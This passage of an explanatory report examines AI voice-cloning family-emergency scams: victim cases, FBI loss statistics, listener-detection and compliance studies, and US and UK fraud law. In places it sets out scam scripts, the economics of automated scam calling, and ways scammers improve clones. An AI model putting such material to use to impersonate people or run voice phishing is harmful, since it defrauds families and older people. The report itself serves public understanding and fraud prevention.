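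### Calls that failed, and a script that worked twice

Around the same time, Carol Colacicco of Meriden, Connecticut, answered a call from an unfamiliar number. She heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing "Mom", and a man told her an alarming story about her daughter. Colacicco stood to lose $25,000. She called her daughter directly, discovered the deception and paid nothing, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026).

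In an earlier fake kidnapping, in 2023, Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona heard her teenage daughter's voice sobbing that she had "messed up". A man then demanded $1 million, and later lowered the demand to $50,000. DeStefano's husband confirmed within five minutes that their daughter was safe, according to Popular Science's *A mom thought her daughter had been kidnapped*. In Martinez, by contrast, once a second parent, Cicco, joined the call, the callers had another bank account they could empty. The man on the line was listening for every sound and threatening to kill Sarah.

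Two years before Brightwell's case in Florida, the same story fooled Peggy Marcinko, a retired nurse in Trumbull, Connecticut. In 2023 she heard her daughter's voice crying for help, and a supposed police officer told her that her daughter had crashed and injured a pregnant woman. Marcinko withdrew $15,000 and gave it to a driver, according to News 12 Connecticut's *Trumbull woman loses life savings after scammers use AI* (2023). *Florida Woman Loses $15K to AI Voice Scam Mimicking Daughter in Distress* (Truță, 2025) reports that Brightwell also lost $15,000. (The Nightly's figure of $23,000 is presumably in Australian dollars.) The same people may have made both calls, or the script, which would fit almost any family with an adult daughter who drives, may have circulated.

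### What shows that the voice was a clone?

News reports describe all of these voices as AI clones, but usually the only specific evidence is that the victim recognised the voice. Del Mastro writes in her testimony that "IT WAS HER VOICE", but she does not mention AI.

Other people have described her case with varying certainty about whether the scammers used AI. Quigley states as a fact that they did, and supports this with an anti-fraud campaigner's general explanation of what cloning software can do. Two days later, Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) was more careful, calling the AI "suspected" in its title. Official records, however, treat the cloning as established. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026), calls it a "clear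 case", though the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. By July, the witness list for the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) described Del Mastro as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam".

The caller may well have used a clone of Sarah's voice. Del Mastro's recognition of her daughter's voice is some evidence of this, and she heard it twice, the second time sounding sad instead of panicked. But two details of her account fit a less targeted call. The man began by asking who she was, which is odd for someone who had made a clone of Sarah's voice to use on her mother, though he could have been confirming that he had the right person. He also mentioned panic attacks before Del Mastro heard the voice, which prepared her for Sarah to sound unlike herself.

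A crying accomplice or a recording of another woman could explain the first plea about as well as a clone. An accomplice can sob convincingly, which cloning software may struggle to do. The second plea is harder to explain without a clone, though by then Del Mastro had believed for four hours that the callers were holding her daughter. In Colacicco's case, the reported word was "Mom", which is not hard to imitate.

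Better evidence of cloning would be a recording of the call, in which software might find traces left by a decoder, or a voice sample and cloning software on a suspect's computer. Somebody involved could also come forward, as the magician did after the Biden robocall. But a live call to a frightened parent may leave only a number in the phone's history. Even a conviction may not establish that the voice was cloned, because a prosecutor can prove that callers lied to get money without proving how they produced the voice.

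### What the FBI counts

The main American figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, released in April 2026, was the first edition to give losses for AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It therefore cannot show whether those losses are rising.

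| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| Investment fraud mentioning AI | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud mentioning AI | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation mentioning AI | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Extortion mentioning AI | 1,764 | $2.9 million |
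| Distress scams | No figure | Over $5 million |

"Distress scams" is the FBI's term for calls that imitate a loved one in trouble. If all of the $5 million in reported losses belongs to the AI total, these scams account for about 0.6% of that total, compared with 71% for investment fraud. The FBI does not plainly say whether it all belongs there. The figure appears in the chapter on AI, straight after a description of voice cloning, but the sentence that gives it mentions only distress scams. It could therefore include calls in which nobody suspected a clone, in which case reported losses to cloned voices would be less than $5 million.

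The figure could also leave out some cases because IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type. Grandparent scams count as confidence fraud, but a fake kidnapping like the one in Martinez could count as extortion, which the FBI defines to include threats of physical harm. A call from a supposed police officer might count as government impersonation.

Even if fake relatives accounted for every dollar lost in those three AI-related categories, the losses would be $29 million, or about 3% of the AI total. The true figure could be higher, because the FBI's breakdown by crime type adds up to 8,868 complaints and about $95 million less than its total.

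The share is small partly because losses to investment fraud are so large, averaging about $145,000 in the AI-related complaints. Reaching $5 million would take more than 900 losses the size of Del Mastro's, or more than 300 the size of Brightwell's. The investment category also covers far more than cloned voices, including computer-written chats and fake celebrity endorsements.

The larger fraud figures cover much more than fake-relative scams, so they are easy to misread as the cost of those scams alone. AARP, which represents older Americans, mentions cloned "family in distress" calls as an example of AI-related fraud and then says that older adults accounted for $352 million of the losses. This is correct, but the $352 million covers all fraud in which a complainant aged 60 or over mentioned AI. The Federal Trade Commission's $3.5 billion figure for impostor scams in 2025 is also much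 broader, since it includes people posing as officials and companies, with or without AI.

### Why the figures could be too low or too high

Many victims never report a fraud, some because they are ashamed and others because they see no point once the money is gone. The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the reported amount, citing estimates from the FBI, the FTC and others. If the same multiple held for distress scams, the reported $5 million would become $35 million to $125 million. This is only a rough guide, because people may be more or less likely to report a fake kidnapping than a bad investment.

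A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad describes, estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That is a little over three times the losses reported to the FBI, a lower multiple than Winters's, whose range would imply at least $147 billion. The comparison is inexact because the FBI's total includes businesses, but the gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain unreported losses are.

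It is also hard to count how many of these scams use AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI, so the count can miss victims who mistook a cloned voice for an actor and include victims who mistook an actor for a clone. News coverage probably makes the second error more common by leading people to attribute any convincing voice to AI, but nobody knows which error is larger.

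The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. Its evidence is that complaints mentioning AI account for $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. This doesn't demonstrate that victims overlooked AI, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters hadn't used it.

In Gallup's survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with about 2% of complaints to the FBI. Arshad notes that even the higher figure may be an undercount, since victims don't always realise that a scammer used AI. But that figure could also include scams in which the victims wrongly suspected AI. The cost of AI scams can't be calculated as 12% of the $68 billion, because the 12% is a share of the number of scams, not of the money lost.

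Security companies' surveys can produce more alarming results, such as that AI voice scams have affected one person in four. "Affected" can include people who received a suspicious call and hung up, or who only know somebody who did. Respondents are no better able than Del Mastro to establish that a voice was synthetic, and the companies sell protection against the scam. The surveys may fairly measure how many people have met or heard of the scam, but they are weak evidence of how many have lost money to it.

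## Can people recognise a cloned relative, and what makes them pay?

When a caller claiming to be Daniel begs his grandmother for bail money, she has to judge whether the voice sounds like him, whether it sounds like a machine, and whether to send the money. A clone can sound just like Daniel and still a little mechanical, and a grandmother who suspects a machine may pay anyway in case she is wrong. Most experiments test only one or two of these judgements, so it is easy to read too much into their results.

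### Does it sound like the person?

Listeners who don't know a speaker usually accept a clone as that person's voice. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the Biden robocall. They played 304 listeners pairs of short clips with different words and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both.

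The median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time when comparing a real clip with a clone of the same speaker, and 100% of the time when comparing two real clips of one speaker. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not simply answering "same person" every time. The clones were still imperfect, since 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, compared with 59% who accepted every real pair.

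Clones were much less convincing a few years earlier. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) asked 200 Americans a similar question about clones made with older software. When participants compared a stranger's real voice with its clone, they accepted the two as the same person in only 17% of answers, were "not sure" in 33% and rejected the clone in half. The comparison with the later study is rough, partly because one version of the 2021 survey told participants about fake speech, which made them more suspicious.

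In both experiments, listeners compared a voice with one they had just heard. The grandmother has to compare the caller's voice with her memory of Daniel's. She knows his voice far better than the listeners knew the speakers' voices, but she may not have heard him cry since he was a small boy.

### Does it sound like a machine?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%. One in five did no better than chance on the clones. Longer clips were easier to judge, but the clips averaged only about five seconds, compared with 40 for the fake Biden message. Yang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a broadly similar average accuracy of 62% for fake audio, though with a wide margin of error because it rested on only eight estimates.

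Such percentages can mislead, because a listener who calls every voice a machine will catch every clone. Researchers therefore use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards one answer. They take the share of real voices that a listener calls human and the share of clones that the same listener calls human. They convert each share into a z-score, its position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract:

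d′ = z(real voices called human) − z(clones called human)

If the two shares are equal, d′ is zero and the listener cannot tell the voices apart, no matter how many clones they label correctly. A listener with no bias towards answering "real" or "clone" gets about 69% of answers right at a d′ of 1 and about 84% at a d′ of 2.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found d′ values close to zero. Their 50 British listeners judged 62% of real voices and 58% of clones to be human. The difference between the z-scores of those shares, 0.31 and 0.20, gives a d′ of about 0.1, too small to distinguish from guessing. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, d′ was 0.13, only just distinguishable from zero.

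Listeners detected voices invented by the same company's software much more easily than voices it had cloned from real people. Their sensitivity (d′) to the invented voices was 1.30 in one experiment and 2.93 in another. People who know synthetic speech mainly from advertisements and online videos may therefore expect a clone to sound more artificial than it does.

Lavan and colleagues' listeners probably did worse than Barrington and colleagues' partly because of how the researchers prepared the recordings. Lavan's team regenerated any clones that had obvious faults and removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned clips. This made the clones sound better and the real voices sound less human. A scammer who needs only one or two sentences can also make several versions and keep the best, so the clones' advantage isn't unrealistic.

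Listeners also judge a voice by comparing it with the others they hear. They judged the same 40 human recordings to be human 81% of the time when these were mixed with invented voices, but only 62% of the time when they were mixed with clones. Someone who answers the phone has nothing else to compare the caller with.

### More suspicion, but not more skill

Listeners have become less willing to accept genuine recordings as real. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged real speech and the output of 138 synthesis systems. In a nearly identical game in 2021, players caught 73% of the fakes and accepted 73% of the real recordings. The new players caught 71% of the fakes but accepted only 64% of the real recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people now distrust all recordings more, but have not become worse at hearing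 the faults in synthetic speech.

Greater distrust cannot fully explain this, because players who call more recordings fake should also catch more fakes, and these players caught slightly fewer. Judging by the averages, their ability to tell fake recordings from genuine ones (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. Most likely, the fakes improved and the players' extra suspicion hid most of the effect. The genuine recordings may also have contributed to the fall, since some came from newer collections.

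| Experiment | Real voices accepted | Synthetic voices caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 73% | 73% | About 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 64% | 71% | About 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 67% | 61% | About 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 62% | 42% | 0.10 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones among invented voices | 72% | 30% | 0.13 |

The values marked "about" are calculated from group averages, so they are less exact than the other two. The online games also included many older or weaker systems. Players caught only 61% of the speech from commercial services, which are the easiest for scammers to get.

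A suspicious script doesn't seem to make the voice easier to judge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two American men and two stock synthetic voices read the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Twenty-two listeners labelled the 16 clips and told the human and synthetic voices apart about as well as if they had guessed (d′ was close to zero). The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

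Bhatti and colleagues also report that listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, which they call below chance. But they counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so the score can't fairly be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study used only four voices, so the result could also depend heavily on those particular speakers.

Listeners said they took pauses, stumbles and "um" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written the same stumbles into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Listeners also distrusted voices that sounded too smooth and treated emotional delivery as proof that the speaker was human, so a scammer's sobbing "Daniel" would probably convince them.

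People may also notice that something is odd without working out why. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark the parts of recordings they suspected were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Yet they rated real and synthetic recordings differently on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the speech sounded.

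This affects parody too. Daniel's sister cannot count on the guests to hear that the voice in her sketch is synthetic, so she has to make clear through the words or the setting that it is a joke.

### Does knowing the voice help?

The listeners in most of these experiments had never heard the speakers before. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people then rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, competence, attractiveness and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

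The strangers tended to rate the clones above the real recordings. People who knew the speakers rated the clones lower or about the same on trustworthiness, competence and attractiveness. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software makes accents and styles of speech more uniform, which strangers tend to like. Friends presumably miss the distinctive features that the software removes.

This is mildly encouraging for the grandmother, who knows how Daniel speaks. But the participants gave their impressions of a voice without having to decide whether to believe a call. Their ratings also rose as clones sounded more like the speaker, so better software may remove any protection familiarity gives.

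In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) found that knowing a voice did not clearly help listeners tell real clips from cloned ones. They played real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners, who also said whether they knew each voice. The listeners were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 28 listeners and 20 clips, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

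Familiarity helped participants in the 2021 survey, who rejected 80% of the clones of Donald Trump and Michelle Obama but only half of the clones of strangers. But those two voices are very well known and the cloning software was much weaker than today's, so the Spanish result is probably the better guide to current clones of famous people.

Studies of celebrity voices are a poor guide to how well people recognise a grandson's, and the few results on more familiar voices differ widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with the cloned voice of a university professor whom the participants knew. They recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases, but this was not necessarily worse than guessing, because they had five possible answers, including "no idea". By contrast, people told recordings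 of themselves from clones with 87% accuracy, as mentioned earlier. Grandparents probably fall somewhere between these results, since they know a grandchild's voice better than students know a professor's.

Neither Rosi and colleagues nor López-Jareño and colleagues tested a relative's voice, in distress, over a phone, without warning. Each of these conditions could change the result. A phone line hides faults in a cloned voice, and listeners can attribute the faults they do hear to distress. López-Jareño and colleagues call for tests with the voices of friends and acquaintances, because these would reveal more about people's vulnerability to phone scams.

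Few of the listeners in these experiments were as old as a typical grandmother. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, but their average age was 35. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age, but they only compared ages up to 49. But older players did worse in the 2021 game, and Wenger and colleagues found that people under 25 were better than people over 45 at judging strangers' voices. Age may therefore matter, but these results cannot show how much it matters at 80.

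### When nobody mentions fakes

People who are asked whether a voice is real know that it might be fake. To see what happens without that hint, Wenger and colleagues interviewed 14 computer science students over Zoom, supposedly about speech recognition and privacy. One of the two interviewers spoke only through clips of their own cloned voice, played from a tablet held near the microphone.

All 14 students answered this interviewer and complied with every request without showing hesitation or suspicion, even though the same software had failed to fool half the participants in the survey. The experiment was small, and the students had little to lose because they had agreed to an interview and expected questions, so it cannot show that they would have sent money. But they would presumably have been much better at spotting the fake if somebody had asked them to listen for one.

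Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes listeners worse at telling real voices from clones. Thirty participants judged real and cloned clips of four newsreaders from American and British television, sometimes while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally reduce their accuracy, and showing them related news footage during the clip improved it.

Fear is much harder to study. Erscoi and Kinnunen tried to influence listeners' trust by priming their emotions, varying the instructions and labelling where recordings came from, and none of these had an overall effect on accuracy. But no ethics committee would let researchers convince a mother that a cartel is holding her daughter, so we can learn little from laboratory experiments about how well Deborah Del Mastro could have judged the voice she heard in Martinez.

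### What people say they would do

Recognition matters only because it might stop someone from paying, so Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) asked about compliance directly in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They randomly assigned 4,100 people, representative of American adults who use the internet, to 37 conditions. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, rated the caller on five-point scales and said whether they would comply. The callers were either AI voices from six systems or humans. The researchers also interviewed 12 people about their reasoning.

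Overall, 16.5% of participants would or might have done what a scam caller asked, but the rate varied widely between the five scams. The table compares the odds of complying (the number of people who would or might comply for each person who would not) with the odds for a call about a MasterCard account.

| Scam | Odds of complying, relative to the MasterCard call | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
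| MasterCard account | 1 | Not stated |
| Gmail account | No significant difference | Not stated |
| Request for a donation | About 3 | 32.6%, human voice |
| Police call about a grandmother | 3.1 | 24.1%, human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | 36.1%, cloned voice |

Odds ratios can make differences in rates sound larger than they are. A rate of 36.1% means odds of about 0.56 to 1. Dividing by the odds ratio of 5.33 gives 0.11 to 1, which implies that roughly 10% of participants would or might have complied with the MasterCard call. The cloned sister was therefore a little under four times as successful as the MasterCard call.

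The MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls all used the same five AI voice systems, so the differences between them must come mainly from the story. Appealing to people's generosity roughly tripled the odds of compliance with the same voices. The sister call differed from the others in both story and voice, and only one system, ElevenLabs, produced it. This experiment can't show how an actress reading the same script would have done.

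People complied with a human stranger asking for a donation almost as often as with the cloned sister (32.6% against 36.1%), so a high compliance rate doesn't require a familiar voice. A charity appeal isn't equivalent to a family emergency, though, because giving to charity is ordinary and people may expect to give only a small amount.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance most strongly, whether or not they thought the caller was human. This supports Heiding and colleagues' view that the message and its delivery matter more than a flawless voice. The support is limited, though, because calling someone persuasive is close to saying that they persuaded you. Participants who found the caller persuasive also tended to find the caller trustworthy and humanlike, so the ratings cannot show which impression came first.

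Participants did not detect AI well either. They correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices, which sounds respectable, but only between 24.3% and 45.8% of the human ones. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, gives equal weight to both kinds of voice:

- At the low end, (70.3 + 24.3) ÷ 2 = 47%.
- At the high end, (70.3 + 45.8) ÷ 2 = 58%.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the low end, participants mistook 76% of human callers for AI, a higher share than the AI callers they correctly identified. Most of their apparent skill came from suspecting nearly everyone. Frequent AI users did no better than people who never used it.

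This suspicion came largely from the script, the same story that makes some people pay. When Heiding and colleagues compared scam calls with neutral ones, participants rated the scam callers as less trustworthy, less persuasive and less humanlike, even when they only read a transcript.

### How far to trust the 36%

Participants in Heiding and colleagues' experiment imagined the situation. They had no money at stake, no stranger on the line rushing them and no reason to fear for anybody. People who calmly say they would hang up might not do so in a panic.

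Participants also had to pretend that a voice they had never heard was their sister's. A good clone of their own sister's voice would probably have moved them more, but they might have recognised a poor one as fake.

The researchers, however, counted unsure participants as complying. This would inflate the figure, since many of them would presumably have called their sister before paying, as Carol Colacicco called her daughter. The real figure could therefore be higher or lower than 36%. That number is best used to compare the sister call with other scams, not to predict what share of people who receive such a call will lose money.

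### What automated calls could earn

Even a low success rate can be profitable if calls are cheap. Bhatti and colleagues describe earlier research showing that a fully automated caller could persuade people to reveal sensitive information. Heiding and colleagues estimated whether such a caller would be profitable. They assumed that building the system would take 260 hours of an engineer's time at $62 an hour, or $16,120. They estimated that, once running, the two best voice systems, ElevenLabs and Sesame, would earn between $1 and $3 an hour after costs, whereas human callers on American wages would lose $27 an hour.

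At a profit of $3 an hour, a scammer would need about 5,400 hours of calls, or 224 days without a break, to recover the cost of building the system. At $1 an hour, it would take 672 days. Using unrounded profits, Heiding and colleagues calculate 226 days for ElevenLabs and 655 for Sesame. They also give 282 days for Google's Gemini but list it among the systems that would lose money, so one of those two statements must be wrong.

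With a single line, the crime does not sound attractive, because the scammer would make a few dollars an hour and need seven months or more to break even. But software can make many calls at once for the same building cost. The scammer would break even in 22 to 67 days with ten lines, and in less than a week with a hundred, provided that there were enough people to call and nobody blocked the numbers.

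A profit of $1 an hour would become a loss if victims paid slightly less often than the researchers assumed. A single payment of $15,000, like Sharon Brightwell's, would nearly cover the cost of building the system.

American wages are also a questionable comparison, because a scammer can hire people in countries where labour is much cheaper. Heiding has replied that in an earlier study of email scams, AI was more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. The same may be true of phone calls, but the email study doesn't establish this, because a live conversation costs more to run than an email.

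The estimate also assumes that software holds the whole conversation. A gang like the one in Martinez, which used the daughter's voice for only a few sentences, would gain little from automating the whole call. Automation would matter more if scammers could use it to open calls to thousands of families and pass the frightened ones to a person.

### The story, the voice and the displayed number

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), the experiment closest to a real family emergency scam, tested only seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found that the cloned voice and trusted number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked.

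Both the people called and the people imitated thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency. The only ready defence they saw was a secret code word that relatives agree on in advance to confirm who is calling.

Seven calls are too few to estimate how often such a scam would succeed. The calls also relied on both the voice and the phone number, so it is impossible to tell which had more effect. Measuring what a familiar voice adds requires a test that changes only the voice.

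In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested whether a cloned voice affects trust, though not in an emergency. Their participants played an investment game, a standard test of trust in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. The other player was a voice agent, and participants trusted it significantly more when it spoke in a clone of their own voice than when it did not. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the effect was the same whether or not the researchers told participants that the agent was a bot.

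If this extends to relatives, a familiar voice could make a request more persuasive even to someone who suspects the caller is a machine. That is a large extrapolation from an investment game, and people may respond unusually to their own voice. But it fits Heiding and colleagues' finding that persuasive callers got what they asked for whether or not participants believed they were human.

The displayed number has been harder to assess. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* describes experiments that varied it in simulated scam calls.

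*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* used a Washington area code, a toll-free number and a number local to the researchers' university. It included the first two because scammers posing as the American tax authority had often appeared to call from such numbers. The researchers also considered the name on the screen. If a scammer fakes a number that the grandmother has saved, her phone may show "Daniel" before anybody speaks.

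None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding a trusted number to a cloned voice. A trusted number plausibly makes people more likely to answer, and it removes an obvious reason for doubt. But it isn't essential, because Del Mastro paid callers who rang from a local number that was not her daughter's.

Of the possible reasons people pay, the story has the strongest evidence. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, changing the story while keeping the same voices roughly tripled the odds of compliance, and in Monroe a supposed lawyer, not a relative's voice, persuaded the family to pay. The cloned voice probably adds to the story's effect, mainly by removing the listener's first doubt about who is in trouble, but no experiment described above measures how much it adds when the voice belongs to the listener's own relative. Measuring that would take a larger version of the seven-pair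 study, in which some people would hear the clone and others would hear a stranger tell the same story from the same phone number.

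## How does the law punish impersonation for money?

In both American and British law, it is enough that the caller lied to get the grandmother's money. A prosecutor does not have to establish whether the voice, the story or the displayed number made her pay. The main American offence, wire fraud, dates from 1952 and the British one from 2006, and neither mentions AI.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

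Wire fraud is fraud that uses phone calls, messages or other electronic communications. Federal judges in the western states can explain it to jurors using the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the closest equivalent is fraud by false representation under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*.

| Element | US wire fraud | UK fraud by false representation | The bail call |
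|---|---|---|---|
| The lie | A false statement capable of influencing someone to part with money or property | A statement that is untrue or misleading, and that the speaker knows is or might be so | The caller is not Daniel, and Daniel is not in jail |
| The money | A scheme to obtain money or property by means of the lie | Intent to gain money or property through the lie, to make someone else lose it, or to put it at risk | The bail payment |
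| The state of mind | Intent to deceive and cheat | Dishonesty | The caller knows the story is false and wants her to pay because of it |
| The means | An electronic communication across state or national borders | Any | A phone call, often from abroad |

The victim need not have believed the lie or lost anything. The call that Carol Colacicco saw through therefore qualifies, as does the one that cost Sharon Brightwell $15,000. The British offence is also complete once the caller makes the false statement with the necessary intent. The statement can be implied, so sobbing "Grandma" in Daniel's voice would be enough. The Fraud Act also covers statements made to a machine, which would include a cloned voice played to a bank's automated voice check.

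The maximum sentence is 20 years for wire fraud and 10 years for fraud under the Fraud Act. Neither the offences nor their maximum sentences depend on how the caller produced the voice.

### Why most jokes fall outside

The sketch at the birthday party fails the first test because "Daniel" deceives nobody. That would still be true if his sister performed it in a theatre and sold tickets. Her audience would be paying to watch an imitation, so she would make money from the clone without deceiving anyone.

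Her prank call is a closer case, since she does mean to deceive. Judges in the western states used to tell jurors that intent to "deceive or cheat" was enough for wire fraud. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for those states, replaced "or" with "and" in *United States v. Miller*. A caller must now intend both to deceive people and to deprive them of money or property through that deception. Briefly frightening someone or luring them to a surprise party doesn't meet that test. A vote isn't property either, so a wire fraud charge would have been a poor fit for the Biden robocall.

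The teenagers behind the "homeless man" prank sent sheriff's deputies out for nothing, at public expense. By the reasoning of *United States v. Walters* (1993), they did not commit fraud, though they may have made a false report. In that case, a federal appeals court reversed a sports agent's conviction for mail fraud, an offence nearly identical to wire fraud. The agent had secretly signed up college athletes in breach of their association's rules, but the court held that losses that are merely byproducts of a deception do not count.

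Suppose, however, that Daniel's sister lets their grandmother transfer the bail money before she confesses, but plans to return it in the morning. Intent to repay is no defence to wire fraud. The Fraud Act also covers temporary gains and losses, though a British jury could still decide that the sister had not acted dishonestly. Prosecutors would probably not pursue such a case, but accepting a payment removes the clearest legal difference between a prank and a scam.

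### Threats and false identities

The threats that made Deborah Del Mastro pay amount to extortion as well as fraud. Under federal law, anyone who sends a threat across state or national borders to kidnap or injure someone, intending to extort money, faces up to 20 years in prison. This applies even though nobody was holding Sarah. British prosecutors could charge blackmail, an unwarranted demand for money backed by menaces, which carries up to 14 years. A prankster who plays a kidnapper without demanding anything would not commit extortion, but the threat itself may still be a crime.

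Many American states also have an offence of criminal impersonation. In New York, a person commits it by impersonating someone else and doing something in that role with intent to gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud another person. The bail call qualifies. The words "benefit" and "injure" could also cover many jokes if courts read them broadly. *People v. Golb* (2014) concerned a man who had sent emails in the names of scholars he disliked and called the emails satire. New York's highest court refused to extend the offence to any injury or benefit, however slight. But it accepted that intent to damage someone's reputation could be enough, so the offence applies to some impersonators who never want money.

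### The ruling on artificial voices

Less than three weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC issued *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice", covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent from the person they call. One of the FCC's reasons, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, was that a clone can convince people that "someone they care about such as a family member" needs them to act.

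The ruling can cover the family emergency scam, even though the word "robocall" suggests a fully automated call. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2024), the restrictions apply even if a live person on the line is controlling the artificial voice. A scammer who types Daniel's pleas and has the clone speak them therefore breaks the rule with a single call, but the supposed lawyer who takes over in his own voice does not.

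This rule depends on whether the person called has consented, and the caller's purpose mostly doesn't matter. The sister's prank call might break it too, depending on whether the grandmother consented to such calls by giving her granddaughter her number. A call from a patient with motor neurone disease who speaks through a synthetic voice might also break it. In September 2024, the FCC proposed further rules on AI calls that included an exemption for callers with speech or hearing disabilities.

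The 2024 ruling still stands, but the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could therefore disagree with the agency about cloned voices, though a machine-made voice is "artificial" on any ordinary reading. The larger problem for a grandmother is finding the caller. If she can, she can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully.

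### The FTC's unfinished rule

The Federal Trade Commission's Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government agency or a business. By mid-2026 the FTC had used it in a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. Its targets included a company accused of posing as the tax authority and several accused of misleading people about health insurance or debt relief, all of which the agency could identify and sue.

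The rule does not cover a caller who poses as Daniel, because Daniel is neither an agency nor a business. It probably covers the second speaker if he claims to be a police officer, but it does not cover him if he claims to be a kidnapper.

The FTC proposed to close this gap in March 2024, in a notice that shares the rule's title, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024). One amendment would have prohibited impersonating individuals, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff listed grandparent scams among the cases it would cover. Another amendment would have made suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation.

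Neither has become law. The FTC dropped the part about suppliers "at this time" in its hearing notice of December 2024 and held a hearing on the rest on 17 January 2025. The timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising, ends with that hearing. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024-2025* (2025) discusses a different rule change, on calls about technical support, but not this one. The agency's 2026 announcement still describes a rule about impersonating governments and businesses. The proposal appears to have stalled, even though some of the strongest critics of the supplier clause, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported the ban on impersonating individuals.

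Even without the ban, the general law against deceptive business practices prohibits impersonating individuals, as the FTC acknowledged. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the provision the agency had mainly relied on for refunds does not allow them. Since then the FTC has depended largely on a narrower power that applies when somebody breaks a specific rule. The ban would have been such a rule, allowing the agency to seek refunds and civil penalties from someone posing as a grandson, as it now can from someone posing as a tax inspector.

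### Who gets caught

Prosecutors have won convictions for family emergency scams without these newer rules. *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty*, a July 2026 announcement by the US Attorney's Office in Massachusetts, describes a ring that took more than $5 million from over 400 people, whose average age was 84. The callers worked in the Dominican Republic. An "opener" pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident, and a "closer" then called, posing as the grandchild's lawyer.

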